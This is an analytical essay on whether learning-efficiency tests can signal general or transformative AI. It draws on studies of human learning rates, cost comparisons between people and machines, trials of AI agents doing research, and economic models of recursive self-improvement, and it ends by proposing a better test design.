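Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its two kinds of error, and one can judge a learning threshold the same way. A system might pass without being general or transformative, or it might have one of those properties and still fail. How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely each error is:

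odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with the property ÷ chance of passing without it)

Suppose a forecaster gives a new system a 10% chance of having the property in question. The table uses invented pass rates to show how passing or failing the test would change that estimate.

| Test, and what it is meant to detect | Pass rate with the property | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
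|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning one kind of task, for general AI | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Learning many kinds of task, for general AI | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Learning many kinds of task, for transformative AI | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |

With these figures, failing either test would be strong evidence that a system is not general, but only passing the broad test would be convincing evidence that it is. Neither passing nor failing would be much evidence about whether a system is transformative.

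### General AI

Systems that are not general could realistically pass a narrow learning test at a high rate. Tsividis and colleagues' EMPA learned block games about as efficiently as people, but nobody would call it general. ARC Prize likewise does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, despite its results on ARC-AGI-3.

Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, a general system could fail a learning test, because the charter doesn't limit how much practice a system can have. ARC Prize's definition requires efficient learning, so under that definition an accurate test of learning efficiency would show whether a system is general.

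But even ARC Prize's definition leaves open which human to compare a machine with. A student who needs twice as many lessons as a classmate still has general intelligence, and a test that fails machines for learning slightly more slowly than the median adult would also fail about half of all adults. But a machine that needs a thousand times as much practice as any person could never get enough practice to learn many skills.

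### How much people differ

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, found that students differ much more in what they know at the start than in how fast they improve. They analysed 1.3 million answers in 27 datasets from online practice systems that gave students feedback on their mistakes. The courses covered mathematics, science and language, from elementary school to college.

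Their statistical model gives each student a starting level and a learning rate. It uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In simplified form:

log odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The starting level and the learning rate each also include an adjustment for the skill, since some skills are easier than others.

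Before practising, students in the lower half of a course typically got about 55% of answers right, and those in the upper half about 75%. Each attempt added about 0.1 to a typical student's log odds of answering correctly, or roughly 2.5 percentage points. Because of the difference in starting levels, a student at the 25th percentile needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th needed about 4. When students were compared by learning rate instead, one at the 25th percentile needed about 8 attempts and one at the 75th about 7.

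*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* found a similar pattern among more than 15,000 students who used the tutoring program MATHia for six geometry topics. The gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from about 4% to 26% of the average rate, depending on the topic. However, some of the model's other estimates were so imprecise that the researchers warned against accepting its results without further checks. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also found nearly parallel learning curves among chemistry students with very different starting levels.

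The small spread in learning rates may come partly from how much of each student's practice the model includes. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original result. In the 20 datasets where it was possible, they then kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in starting levels hardly changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%.

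Learning curves usually flatten with practice, so a straight line fitted to hundreds of attempts is less steep than one fitted to the first ten. Many tutoring systems also let students move on after mastering a skill, so fast learners contribute fewer attempts. Applying the 118% increase to typical values from the datasets gives about nine attempts for a student at the 25th percentile to get from 65% to 80% accuracy, and about five for one at the 75th. This is a rough calculation. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the true spread, but they show that it is unsafe to treat the original figure as a fact about learners.

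Another problem is that the model counts only the practice attempts after the lesson. In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak points out that a student who understands a lecture immediately will start practice at 75%, and the model will count this as knowledge rather than fast learning. Skycak, who has taught mathematics to advanced schoolchildren, also argues that students at the 75th percentile learn 1.5 to 2 times as fast as those at the 25th. This claim is hard to reconcile with the figures of seven and eight attempts, but his point about the lecture holds even if the learning rates are identical.

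Skycak describes a boy who got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after about 400 practice problems, while five pupils in his accelerated class did about 4,000 each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. Skycak had already tutored the boy for three years, and one exceptional pupil can't show how common such differences are. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, a small study of people learning to program in Python, the fastest learner went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest.

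Differences in learning speed between people are tiny compared with the ratios of hundreds or thousands in many comparisons of people and machines. AlphaStar's result would be the same whether it was compared with a fast or a slow learner. But once a machine is within a factor of two or three of people, the choice of person can decide whether it passes the test.

If a model reads a manual and gets the first exercise right, a test that counts only exercises can't show whether the model learned from the manual or already knew the answer. A tester has to measure the model's performance before and after it reads the manual.

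### Different measures, people and tools

Suppose several learners each practise a new bookkeeping procedure until they reach 95% accuracy. The human trainees earn $25 an hour. All the figures are invented.

| Learner | Practice cases | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trainee | 30 | 12 | $300 |
| Median trainee | 40 | 16 | $400 |
| Slow trainee | 75 | 30 | $750 |
| Machine | 60 | 2 | $600 |
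| Machine with a searchable rulebook | 20 | 1 | $350 |

Without the rulebook, the machine takes fewer hours than any of the trainees, but only the slow trainee needs more practice cases or costs more. With the rulebook, the machine needs fewer cases than any of the trainees, though the fast trainee is still cheaper. The trainees might also do better with a rulebook, so in a fair test, either everyone or nobody would have it.

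Only the number of practice cases measures sample efficiency, but an employer may care more about hours or cost. A single pass mark doesn't show these differences. The result for Astra's games also depends on whether one counts the moves made or the money spent.

### Transformative AI and automated research

A system might pass a learning test without being transformative, because an efficient learner could still be too expensive to transform the economy. A system that fails might also be transformative, most importantly if it could do AI research, because it might then invent efficient learners.

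According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to do this, but Patel leaves open whether it can work. One reason for optimism is that researchers can score progress in sample efficiency automatically. They can fix the amount of training text, as the BabyLM contest does, and have agents try thousands of training methods to see which produces the best model. But the method that does best on a fixed set of language tests might not help a system learn surgery or sales, and finding one that helps may take more than trying variations.

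Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research speeds up by less than that because programming is only part of the work. If programming used to take half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

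In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so the ratings may reflect the models' blind spots. A task that Claude leads may also matter less than one that people keep for themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

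Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, relied partly on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also criticises the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A threshold based on full automation could therefore miss much of the acceleration.

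Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

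The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small, unsuitable datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

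These were partly failures to learn from experience. The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the data or the method, as they needed to. More practice time would not have helped an agent that used its feedback this way.

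Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might also do better. It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. Agents have beaten human experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and a company might make a lot of progress through improvements of that kind.

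There is also some evidence that models can judge which direction research should take. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview chose the better next step in 64% of 129 cases where human researchers had taken a detour. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall, because the sample included only cases where people had chosen badly. The model might have made mistakes in cases where they chose well.

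### When research would speed itself up

Even fully automated research would not necessarily accelerate. Better AI helps to find better algorithms, which in turn make AI better, but each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop is strong enough to accelerate without extra researchers or computers. In their main version, this happens when:

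return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computers.

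Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with an index from Epoch AI. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, about 0.6 times the required gain. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it 4 times as productive.

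The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. The figure has also been rising. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that research was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, but weak evidence about the following year.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each cost $1 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from $2 million to $1.1 million, but further improvements to it can't bring the total below $1 million. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part too.

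Learning efficiency affects whether such an acceleration would reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed for other work. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms while a shortage of data limits its abilities in other areas. In that case, companies would have automated part of AI research without producing transformative AI. If the new algorithms needed much less data, the shortage would matter less and the acceleration could spread.

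Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past progress in algorithms has helped models learn more from their data. Patel instead credits recent AI progress mainly to the data itself. If he is right, automating today's kind of AI research would not necessarily make AI learn more efficiently.

### What a usable threshold would specify

A better threshold for general AI would start with a wide range of tasks, drawn at random from a list that includes office work, science, games, practical skills and dealing with people. The list should be public, but the tasks should be new. Fifty tasks would give only a rough answer, because a system that passed 45 of them could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 79% to 96% across the whole list.

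Each task would need a limit on experience, measured in suitable units such as worked examples, conversations or hours with a machine. Testers could set the limit by teaching the task to people with no training in it and recording how much practice each needs to reach a useful level. Requiring the median person's learning speed would be too strict, so the 25th percentile is a better pass mark. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, this one should include people who never reach the useful level and count them as slower than everyone who does.

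Testers can measure the effect of a model's prior knowledge, even though they can't remove it. They could test every participant before the lesson, after it and after each round of practice, then publish the whole learning curve. They could also invent some of the rules, so that a system that merely recalled the usual ones would give wrong answers. A system that scores 90% before the lesson has shown skill but has little room left to show learning, so testers should replace the task.

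A month later, after learning other things, people and machines would retake the test without the lesson. The machine could use its own notes as long as people could use theirs. Its developer could retrain it on the machine's records from the test, but not on extra examples from experts, because those would exceed the limit on experience.

Finally, the testers would change a rule partway through some tasks without announcing it and count how many more examples each learner needed to recover. The Metaculus and AI Impacts milestones limit practice, but they don't require this kind of adjustment or lasting memory. Testers should also report each task's hours, cost and tools separately from the learning score.

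Passing a learning test would be strong evidence of general learning ability. Anyone who thinks general AI also requires perception, broad knowledge or reliable performance would still need to test those separately. To judge whether the AI is transformative, we would also need evidence about costs, use and automated research.

### Early or late warning

Narrow learning tests are likely to signal general AI to forecasters too early. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within about six months, and it is still unclear how far that ability extends beyond the test. The broad test would give fewer false alarms, but writing the tasks, teaching people and waiting a month to test memory could take longer than the time between one leading model and the next.

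Whether passing a learning test would give early warning of transformative AI depends on what is holding transformative AI back. If the main obstacle is that AI can't learn jobs that rely on private information and keep changing, a system could pass years before the economic effects appear, because companies would still have to reorganise their work. But if AI systems that learn inefficiently automate AI research first, a pass would come too late to be a warning, and the first system to pass might itself be a product of the acceleration that forecasters wanted to predict.

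Forecasters therefore also need to watch research directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with each new model would show whether agents were getting better at choosing experiments and responding to criticism. If those measures rose quickly, a failed learning test would be a poor reason to expect AI to take many more years to transform the economy.
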